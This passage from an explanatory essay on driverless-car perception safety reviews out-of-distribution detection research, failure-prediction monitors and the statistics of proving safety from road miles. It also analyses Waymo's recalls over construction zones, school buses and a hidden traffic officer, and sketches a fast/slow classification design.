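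Distance methods look one step earlier in the network. Just before it computes its raw scores, the network represents the object as a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers, its features. Developers run the training images through the network, record the average features of each class, and measure how far a new object lies from the nearest average. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance (here squared):

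distance = smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the new object's feature list, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. If one feature typically varies by 2 units and an unrelated one by 0.5, a deviation of 2 units adds 1 to the distance for the first feature and 16 for the second. A simpler method stores the features of all the training images and measures the new object's distance to, for example, the fifth nearest.

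Reconstruction methods use a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Developers train the network on familiar images until the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels is small. After training, the method flags an image as unfamiliar if this difference is large. A network trained only on cyclists, pedestrians and cars should rebuild a deer badly, perhaps with something like wheels where the legs were. A method called ViM applies the same idea to features. It finds the directions in which the features of familiar images mostly vary, and measures how much of a new object's feature list these directions don't account for.

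Reconstruction can fail because a network may learn to rebuild edges and textures so well that it rebuilds the deer too. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, and found that its reconstruction error could fail completely as a warning sign.

A perfect statistical model of familiar images would not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues show this with an example in which each input is a single number instead of an image. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the correct model of the familiar inputs, −2 and +2 are equally improbable, although +2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Given one random input of each kind, a detector using this model identifies the unfamiliar one about 86% of the time. Treating larger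 numbers as more suspicious raises this to 92%, but developers would have no reason to choose that rule unless they had already seen some unfamiliar inputs.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method can work in every situation. In their setting, the training data come only from known classes. In use, some unknown fraction of inputs comes from other classes. The risk R of a rule is its average loss on this mixture, and the rule loses by mislabelling or rejecting a known object or by accepting an unknown one. Detection is learnable, for a given set of situations and a given set of rules H, if some algorithm A satisfies this inequality in every one of those situations:

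average over training sets S of [R(A(S)) − lowest risk of any rule in H] ≤ ε(n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. With enough data, the algorithm must get arbitrarily close to the best available rule, and the same ε(n) must hold everywhere.

A classifier cannot reliably tell that it has never seen something if known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose that at dusk half of all cyclists appear as an indistinct shape, and so do half of all deer. On one road, 10% of the objects are deer and the rest are cyclists. Labelling the shape "cyclist" is then wrong for 5% of all objects, and labelling it "unknown" is wrong for 45%. On another road, 90% of the objects are deer, and the two figures are reversed. The training data contain only cyclists and are the same for both roads, so the algorithm has to treat the shape the same way on both, however many pictures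 of cyclists it is trained on. Whichever label it gives, its error rate on one of the roads is 40 percentage points above the lowest possible. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its error rate is 20 points above the lowest possible on both.

A problem can be learnable even if the best available rule for it is poor. If only one object in 10,000 were a deer, the best rule would always label the shape "cyclist", and an algorithm that learned this rule perfectly would still miss half the deer.

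Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable when there is no overlap at all. A finite training set always leaves spaces between the examples, and nothing in the data shows whether a given space belongs to cyclists or to something else. They then looked for conditions under which detection is learnable:

- If known and unknown inputs never overlap, and the rules come from a standard fully connected network that is large enough, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^150,528 possible images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the guarantee has little practical value.
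- If the known data can follow only a finite number of distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule is close to the best both on the known data and on every kind of unknown data that might accompany it. (This result also requires the inputs to lie within a bounded region.)
- If a clear gap separates known from unknown inputs, detection is learnable under fairly mild further conditions. Pictures that differ in both subject and style are likely to have such a gap.

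Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain why a gap helps so much. If every unknown input lies more than a distance τ from every known one, the algorithm can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unknown input, and it will reject fewer known ones as the examples fill the known region. If that region has a limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Garov and Chaudhuri confirm that the absence of overlap alone is not enough, even under a looser definition of learning that drops the common ε(n). But they show that some other assumptions work in place of a gap, such as that the probability of known inputs varies smoothly from point to point.

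Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. They repeat this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends the results to a measure that does not depend on a particular threshold. For a car, the theorems leave open the factual question of whether there is a gap. There probably is one between cyclists and a sofa on the road, but there may be none between pedestrians and people on electric scooters.

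### The gap can disappear inside the network

Even a large difference between deer and cyclists is useful only if the network's features preserve it. Li and colleagues argue that nothing in training pushes a classifier to preserve it, because training favors features that separate the known classes from one another, and those features may not separate the known classes from anything else.

They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because nothing in training had required the network to tell them apart. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 53.7%. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%.

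The confidence methods have a different problem. They measure doubt about which label to choose, and a photograph of several familiar objects can leave the classifier undecided even though nothing in it is new. When Li and colleagues tested how well the methods separated such photographs from novel ones, the AUROC was only about 60%. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures, which belonged to no known class but produced about as much confidence as familiar images. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

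Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how uncertain the network's weights remain after training. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as developers collect more familiar data. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, it would vanish, even though the network had never seen an airplane.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks trained on more varied images do better. To estimate how much better, they trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from Meta's DINOv2, this classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a difficult test. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which may be slightly too strong, because a more complex classifier might have separated the images better using the same features. The real detectors did considerably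 worse, mainly because most features are irrelevant to any given kind of novelty, and the relevant ones vary by kind.

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived and has no easy fix. Their experiments support the narrower claim that doubt and distance are imperfect proxies for novelty, and that they fail most on unfamiliar things that resemble familiar ones. These proxies can still be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that detectors perform reasonably well on many benchmarks, and suggest that the benchmark data may have favourable properties such as a gap.

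### Training with examples of the unknown

Developers can also train the network on pictures of objects outside the known classes. With outlier exposure, they add a penalty that pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all the known classes on these pictures. Alternatively, they can add an extra class for "anything else".

Li and colleagues consider the extra class the most natural remedy, but doubt that it suits driving, where the unfamiliar objects differ each time. In one of their experiments, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the network learned "anything else" from pictures of cups and skyscrapers. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

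Van den Bergh and colleagues tested the extra class on a larger scale, combining five ways of training a network with five ways of scoring its output. They divided ImageNet photographs into known classes, outside classes for training, and unknown classes that appeared only in the test. The three groups had little in common in the easy test and were closely related in the hard one. The table shows the best result from any combination. The last two columns give the share of known images that the system both accepted and labelled correctly when the threshold let through 10% or 1% of the unknown images.

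| Test | AUROC | Accuracy with no rejection | 10% of unknowns let through | 1% of unknowns let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.5% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 75.9% |
| Medium | 90.3% | 76.9% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| Hard | 89.5% | 86.5% | 69.1% | 26.6% |

In the easy test, the system can reject almost all the unknown images with very little loss in recognising the known ones. In the hard test, the AUROC still looks respectable, but a system that lets through only one unknown image in 100 correctly recognises little more than a quarter of the known ones. Neither result applies directly to a car, because these networks learned from scratch on part of ImageNet and saw each object only once.

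The extra class gave the best AUROC in all three tests, which counts against the more pessimistic reading of Li and colleagues. However, its AUROC was at most 1.4 percentage points higher than that of the best method that used no outside pictures.

Outlier exposure had performed very well on small collections, but on the medium and hard tests it often did worse than ordinary training. Van den Bergh and colleagues trace this to what they call magnitude collapse. The penalty trains the network to give outside pictures features close to zero. If some outside pictures resemble a known class, the features of that class shrink too, and the system starts to reject its members. They reproduced the effect with handwritten digits as the known classes and letters as the outside pictures. A related method, which shrinks the features explicitly, recognised between 58% and 89% of the 1s, depending on the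 scoring method, but at least 97% of every digit other than 1 and 9. Recognition of the 1s fell because they look like the letters i and l.

This side effect could be dangerous in a car. If developers used pictures of scooter riders as outside examples, the network might become worse at recognising pedestrians who look like scooter riders, while its average scores hardly changed. The attempt to make the system safer would then have caused a systemic fault.

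### Most alarms would be false

Novel objects are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel objects and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that one object in 10,000 is novel. Out of a million objects, 100 are novel, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 familiar objects, which is 49,995. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

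(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019

About one alarm in 500 would be real. If a car passes 1,000 objects an hour, it gets a false alarm every 72 seconds and a real one about every ten and a half hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only one familiar object in about 10,500 and still catch 95% of the novel ones.

These assumptions favor the detector. In Li and colleagues' tests, the confidence methods missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when they flagged 5% of familiar ones. At those rates, at most one alarm in 1,250 would be real.

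How much it helps to require several alarms in a row depends on whether errors are independent from frame to frame. If they were, only 0.0125% of familiar objects (0.05³) would cause three consecutive false alarms, while the detector would still flag 86% of novel ones three times running. About 40% of the alarms would then be real. But errors caused by an object's looks persist, as with the flowery bicycle, and so would many false alarms. The true share of real alarms probably lies between these two cases, and developers would have to measure it on video.

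The harm from false alarms also depends on how the car responds. Emergency braking every 72 seconds would make a car unusable and endanger the drivers behind it. Slowing slightly, or running a slower check on the object, would do much less harm. The system could also ignore alarms about anything far from the car's path. Novel objects are also more common in some places than in others. If one object in 100 were novel, as might happen around an accident or a building site, about one alarm in six would be real.

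### Predicting mistakes instead of novelty

Novelty and danger do not always coincide, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a safety monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches, whether or not the inputs were unusual.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor on this principle to predict whether the object detector YOLOv8 has missed a person. For each image, the monitor takes YOLOv8's internal features and a description from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training on about 58,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, makes the angle small when YOLOv8 has found everyone and large when it has missed someone. In use, the monitor rejects an image as unsafe when the angle is large.

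On 2,693 test photographs, YOLOv8 alone found 64.3% of the people. In the images the new monitor accepted, with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, YOLOv8 found 84.5%. Three standard OOD methods raised the figure to 65.5% at most. They were barely better than guessing at separating images with a missed person from the rest, with AUROCs between 52.5% and 54.3%, compared with 92.9% for the monitor. This is strong evidence that novelty and error are different, at least on ordinary photographs.

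The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new monitor learned from labelled examples of YOLOv8's mistakes and the standard methods did not. A simpler monitor that used the same labels and only the DINO descriptions reached 69.1%, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement. The gain is also smaller than it may appear, because the monitor doesn't find the people YOLOv8 missed, and the car still has to handle the images the monitor rejects.

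The monitor performed worse when conditions changed. On photographs taken in rain, snow or fog, the share of people YOLOv8 found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, so it still missed more than a quarter of the people in images the monitor accepted as safe. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, mostly artistic ones such as cartoons and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. On sketches, two of the standard OOD methods did better than the new monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that these methods do relatively well there because unfamiliarity and failure tend to coincide in such extreme styles.

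To predict mistakes, developers must also decide in advance which ones matter. Zimmermann and colleagues chose failures to detect people, which is sensible for a first test. They could label these failures because COCO marks where the people are. Such a monitor has no training signal for a missed deer or fallen load unless someone has labelled those objects too.

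## Does the record of driverless cars show that failures can be fixed one at a time?

A monitor trained on labelled mistakes needs someone to have noticed those mistakes first, and developers notice many of them only once cars are on the road. The incremental approach is therefore a cycle in which a fleet drives, something goes wrong, engineers change the software, and the fleet drives again. Waymo has been through this cycle several times in public. Its record is informative, although a large number of road miles is weaker evidence than it seems.

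### What miles can prove

Suppose a fleet has harmful failures at a constant average rate of r per mile, each independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without any is e^(−rn). A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below r needs a failure-free run so long that it would have had at most a 5% chance of happening at rate r:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

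Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the fleet would have to drive without a death. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. That measurement would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

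It takes far fewer miles to measure the rate of common events. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in Phoenix have 1.98 injury crashes per million miles, so 1.5 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. A company can therefore establish a good average for injuries fairly quickly and still know little about deaths.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. If 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's latest recalls, each drove 150 miles a day, they would need more than 13 months to cover 275 million miles. Waymo releases new software much more often than that. Strictly speaking, each release is a new system that has not yet driven any miles. Most of the old evidence probably still applies, but the developer needs a reason to believe the change did not introduce a new failure.

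In aviation and other critical industries, engineers get that reason from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that these industries typically require less than one failure in a billion demands (occasions on which the system has to act), and that testing alone cannot establish this. Engineers therefore also rely on a nearly complete account of how the system works and what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an account infeasible for neural networks, whose inner workings emerge from training and are opaque. They welcome recent improvements in reliability but don't count them as assurance.

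### Hazards that do not thin out

Fixing failures one at a time works well if a few causes account for most of them. Koopman and Widen fear that many failures instead come from a heavy tail of rare causes, in which case this approach would work badly.

Consider two invented fleets, each with one failure per 25,000 miles at the start. In both, engineers repair every cause perfectly the first time it produces a failure. The first fleet has 40 causes, each of which produces a failure once per million miles. The second has 10 causes that strike once per million miles, 100 that strike once per 10 million, 1,000 that strike once per 100 million, and 10,000 that strike once per billion. After n miles, a cause with rate r is still undiscovered with probability e^(−rn), so the expected failure rate is:

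remaining rate = sum of r × e^(−rn) over all causes

| Miles driven so far | 40 common causes | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One failure per 25,000 miles | One failure per 25,000 miles |
| 10 million | One per 550 million miles | One per 44,000 miles |
| 100 million | Practically none | One per 79,000 miles |
| 1 billion | Practically none | One per 272,000 miles |

The second fleet improves, but after a billion miles and about 7,400 perfect repairs, it is only 11 times better than when it started, and almost all its remaining failures come from causes nobody has seen yet. Real repairs are not perfect and can introduce new causes of failure.

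Nobody knows how heavy the tail is for real cars. One indication is whether new kinds of failure keep appearing as the cars drive more miles. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 US cities, kept running into situations they weren't prepared for. A heavy tail would produce this pattern, but so would expansion alone, since each new city has its own road layouts, weather and customs. If the fleet stopped expanding, it might stop running into new situations.

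Safety standards address unknown hazards by requiring developers to follow a process and argue that their product is safe enough. Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They must then reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones, through exploratory driving and simulation, for instance, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, developers also track indicators in the field that would reveal a false assumption, and revise the safety case when one does. A car that drives into a closed lane is then evidence against part of the safety case, even if nobody gets hurt. Neither standard sets a number of miles to drive or an acceptable level of risk.

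### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's average safety record is very good. In June, The American Bazaar (2026) reported the company's own figures, which showed 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over more than 170 million miles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo has since claimed 95% fewer serious crashes.

Such percentages can be based on very few crashes. Suppose, with invented counts, that Waymo had 3 serious crashes over miles in which human drivers would have had 39. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's expected number of crashes would run from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 4-fold to 63-fold. Even a 4-fold reduction would be a large improvement. Safety is harder to judge from deaths, which are rarer. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about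 1.9 deaths in 170 million miles, and an equally safe fleet would have a 16% chance of causing none.

The IIHS comparison, which doesn't depend on Waymo's own analysis, has a firmer statistical basis because it counts all crashes. A rate of 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million miles implies roughly 64 crashes. If they were independent, a true rate anywhere between 0.99 and 1.63 per million miles could have produced that count by chance. If the human rate of 4.06 is treated as exact, the reduction is between 60% and 76%, so luck is not a plausible explanation for Waymo's advantage.

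The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But the number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year because the company put more cars on the road. For example, if a fleet drove four times as far and its crash rate fell by a quarter, the number of crashes would triple. Passengers benefit from the lower rate, but the city's police officers and road crews encounter three times as many crashes.

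These figures provide little evidence about freeway driving. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways only in November 2025, so most of the 170 million miles must come from ordinary streets.

### Entering freeway construction zones

Problems on the freeways appeared within six months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the regulator, begins with incidents in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into construction zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on how the cars detect and respond to closures.

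On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area. Waymo was less definite about the cause here, saying that the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", not recognising the construction zone, or both. In the first case, the car would have recognised the zone but treated something else, such as a nearby vehicle, as the greater danger. Better recognition would help only in the second case, and the filing does not give the number of cars in each.

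Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, which for a robotaxi company means changing software on cars it owns. To address both explanations, engineers improved the recognition of construction zones and gave the zones higher priority relative to other hazards. They also made the car slow down when it detects that it might be in one, which helps even when the car isn't certain. Waymo also changed its operations to keep vehicles away from planned construction and to give remote staff a larger role if a car entered a zone anyway.

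Freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software four days later. The press reported the return about a month afterwards, in Holt's (2026) *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, from the French technology site Clubic, describes the return as gradual.

Waymo cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November a car also tried to overtake two California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. That same day Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways. The aim was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall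 filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV cited the attempt to pass the highway patrol and a case in which three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. (Press accounts date the three-car entry to 5 November, so it is unclear whether this is the one Waymo dates to 9 November.) According to CBS News, the DMV noted that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the entries in May. The ban will stay until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond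 to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other situations, so a good average crash rate would not be enough to lift it.

Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers all 4,488 vehicles. The recall includes both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, so the problem is not confined to the older equipment. Wilkins quotes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the words to the DMV, but his link leads to the recall filing. This wording is more plainly about recognition than the June filing's, and it also includes a failure to act. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filing, likewise describes eight cars that failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction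 vehicles.

None of the 11 entries since October caused a collision or an injury. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, over a failure that fits neither category. According to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report, the recall followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Tiền Phong reports that the car recognised the officer's signal to stop and stopped before the line, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. Once the intersection ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

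Waymo found that the software did not reliably treat a traffic director's command as still in effect while that person was out of sight. The fault was in the world model, which should have retained the command even when the sensors could no longer confirm it. The classifier had worked correctly, and no competing goal seems to have outweighed the command. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November and knows of no other collision from this cause.

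### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is unusually clear about the cause in the school-bus case. It describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for such a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and for some time that feature had not caused this behaviour. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, the company changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus "may be impeding" the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then move out of the way.

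So the cars recognised the school bus and initially did the right thing. Then a mistaken prediction activated a courtesy rule that was sensible elsewhere, and the rule overrode the duty to wait. The prediction software may have performed well by its own measures, and the courtesy rule did what its designers intended. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failures" for cases like this, in which components that each work as required interact in a way nobody anticipated. Millions of earlier miles with the courtesy rule were no evidence of how it would behave with the new predictions.

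Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. The company found the cause in October, after noticing that its cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November it updated every affected car so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. In December it decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. The recall filing lists 12 police citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions.

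Field monitoring caught a fault within weeks, engineers traced it to a specific change, and the whole fleet received a repair, as the incremental approach intends. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update. The company replied that its cars had improved significantly around school buses and had received no citations since March.

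The statement that most incidents came after the repair is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the faulty software was on the road for about two months before the repair, and about twelve months passed between the repair and the inquiry. If the fleet had driven the same distance each month, 55% of the incidents would have come after the repair even if it had cut the rate of illegal passes by 80%. Still, a complete repair should have left no incidents from this cause, so either the repair was incomplete or the cars had other reasons for passing buses, and NHTSA intends to find out which. In at least one later case, a remote human helper gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus, an error that no change to the car's priorities would have prevented.

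Waymo's point about citations has some merit. The 12 citations fell within 51 days, about one every four days. At that rate, even two weeks of school without a citation would suggest an improvement, and Waymo reports more than seven months without one, though that includes the summer holidays. But a car can pass a school bus illegally without getting a citation. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing the street.

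### Do the repairs carry over to new cases?

Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones is the best evidence that failures cannot be fixed one at a time. Waymo had identified the hazard, retrained or reprogrammed the cars for it, and tested the result, but within five months cars were again driving into lanes marked with cones. Traffic cones are among the most familiar things on any road, unlike the novel objects that the critics worry about most, and Waymo's engineers knew exactly which situation they were trying to fix.

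According to Clubic's summary of his comments to The Verge, Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher who made the case against average risk with William Widen, believes that Waymo's cars have mishandled subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the company moved to end-to-end AI, which learns to drive from examples. Such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual context. This explanation fits Salay and Czarnecki's argument from concepts fairly well. A lane is closed because someone has decided to close it, and the cones only signal that decision. A person who understands this will not treat a wide gap in the row as an entrance, but a network that has learned what closures usually look like might. However, Koopman was interpreting the incidents from outside the company, and the recall filings do not confirm that the driving network was at fault.

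The numbers of entries do not show whether the June repair helped. Waymo's earlier filing lists 13 cars in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the later one lists 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The counts are similar, but the fleet grew between the two periods and started freeway service in Austin, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen, perhaps by a lot. Waymo has not published the freeway mileage needed to check.

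The entries also came in clusters, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. Such clusters would be very unlikely if cars failed independently and rarely, so they suggest faults shared by the whole fleet. Seven cars at one site are statistically closer to one failure than to seven, which leaves even less data for judging the repair. Clusters are also more dangerous than the count implies, because a road crew may face several cars in a row.

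The hazard is harder to fix on freeways than on city streets because cars move faster. Clubic notes that braking is enough to get out of most confusing situations at 15 to 40 km/h. At 100 km/h, if a remote helper takes ten seconds to answer a question, the car travels about 280 metres in the meantime. A cautious response that works downtown may therefore come too late on a freeway, or create a new danger.

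There is also substantial evidence for the opposite reading. Waymo's crash rate has fallen while the company has repeatedly found individual faults and tried to repair them, not always successfully. The closed-lane entries and school-bus passes that led to these recalls caused no reported collisions. That may have been partly luck, but the cars also have several layers of protection. Waymo pointed out in the school-bus filing that the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while a car passed a bus. A car that wrongly enters a construction zone can still brake for a worker if it recognises the worker in time. Waymo also withdrew its cars quickly after several of the worst incidents, taking them off the freeways a day after the May entries and two days after those of 9 November.

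Withdrawing cars from hazardous roads is also a repair, and probably the most dependable one, because the network doesn't have to learn anything. But the company has to know where the hazard is. The change of 6 November was meant to keep cars away from closed lanes and failed within three days, so Waymo had to stop using freeways altogether. Making withdrawal the usual remedy would hardly solve the problem, because the cars would be safe only within a shrinking operational design domain.

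Bloomfield and Rushby describe recovering from failures and adapting as a reasonable strategy for new technologies where society can accept some failures, but an unsuitable one where a failure would be irreversible on a large scale. By most people's standards, single robotaxi crashes are failures that society can accept, particularly if human drivers would have caused more. Learning by trial and error is harder to defend when it endangers road workers or schoolchildren who never chose to take part.

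The record therefore supports the incremental camp on average safety, since a fleet can become several times safer than human drivers through one repair after another. It also supports the critics, because even then no one may be able to put a limit on how often a particular failure will happen, such as cars entering a closed lane next month. The record so far doesn't show that a different design would have done better, since no fleet of comparable size uses one.

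The recalls also suggest that a different design would have to change more than the classifier, because the documented faults in Waymo's cars lie largely in what the software concluded from a correct observation. Only the April entries in Phoenix were plainly failures to recognise something, as Waymo described them. The cars that passed school buses had recognised them, and the car in the May collision had read the officer's signal. In another recall, over flooded roads, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that "may slow but not stop" after detecting the water. A perfect classifier would have prevented none of these three. Classification was much more directly involved in the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle. Adding a reasoning step after the classifier would not automatically help, because in the school-bus case the software's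 first response was right and a later inference overrode it.

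## Can slow reasoning correct a fast classifier?

Waymo's cars had correctly stopped for school buses, but a later inference made them drive on. Salay and Czarnecki also want a second process that can overrule the first, but they require that its answer never be worse than the first, a condition Waymo's software did not meet. They published their design as a sketch, without a working system or experiments, so any evidence for it has to come from later systems that divide the work similarly.

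### The psychology behind the design

Psychologists commonly distinguish Type 1 thinking, which is quick and automatic, from Type 2 thinking, which is slow, conscious and step-by-step. In the dominant account, the fast process always supplies a default answer, and the slow one intervenes only when a problem is hard or new enough and the person cares enough about it. People who feel sure of their first answer are less likely to reconsider it.

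One visual pathway in the brain turns the image on the retina into a representation that changes little with angle, lighting or partial obstruction. People can classify some kinds of object in as little as 250 to 290 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres. In yes-or-no judgements that take less than about 1.5 seconds, the brain seems to gather evidence until the evidence crosses a threshold. A lower threshold makes answers quicker but more often wrong.

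Salay and Czarnecki add that a hurried answer should err on the side of caution. If something appears suddenly and could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, the car should assume a pedestrian, because it will then drive more conservatively. They admit that there is little psychological evidence for this, since most research on risky decisions under time pressure concerns gambling, where hurried people may take greater risks. This part of the design is therefore ordinary safety engineering, not an imitation of how people think.

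### One cyclist, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h at dusk, and 60 metres ahead there is a woman on a bicycle covered in flowers. The percentages below are invented.

1. A network called the object normaliser converts her image into a standard form, as if she were in even light and at a standard angle, with nothing in front of her. It leaves the flowers, which are part of the object. Researchers call a closely related problem inverse graphics: working back from a picture to the shape, lighting and camera position that produced it.
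2. A fast classifier compares the result with stored examples of each class. The flowers hide the frame and much of the wheels, so no class matches well. The classifier gives 48% for cyclist, 42% for pedestrian and 10% for car.
3. The system tests whether this is good enough. If it requires 90% confidence, it isn't.
4. The system checks whether there is time to continue. The car needs about seven seconds to reach her, so there is. Had she emerged from behind a van ten metres away, the car would have had to act on the result of step 2.
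5. The slow process forms hypotheses, such as a cyclist on a decorated bicycle or a pedestrian pushing a flower cart. It then puts yes-or-no questions to the normalised image: Are the coloured patches flowers? Are there wheels beneath the person?
6. A fast classifier answers each question. If its answer is unclear, the system can start another round of reasoning about that question alone. Once it has established that the patches are flowers, the slow process can disregard them.

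The value of a question depends on how differently its classifier responds under each hypothesis. Suppose the wheel classifier answers yes for 80% of cyclists and 5% of pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki have logical rules in mind more than probabilities, but Bayes' rule shows what a yes is worth:

new odds of cyclist to pedestrian = (48 / 42) × (0.80 / 0.05) ≈ 18 to 1

Leaving cars aside, one good question has raised the probability of "cyclist" from 53% to 95%.

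### Three requirements and a rule

The design must meet three safety requirements, with human performance as the baseline for each. It must classify both typical and atypical objects accurately. It must support both urgent and non-urgent decisions. It must also cope with awkward angles, poor light and similar conditions as far as people can.

The slow process serves the first requirement, and the normaliser serves the third. For urgent decisions, the car has only the fast classifier, which may be wrong about atypical objects. When the classifier's confidence is low, it could report every plausible class, and the car could take an action that is safe for all of them, if one exists.

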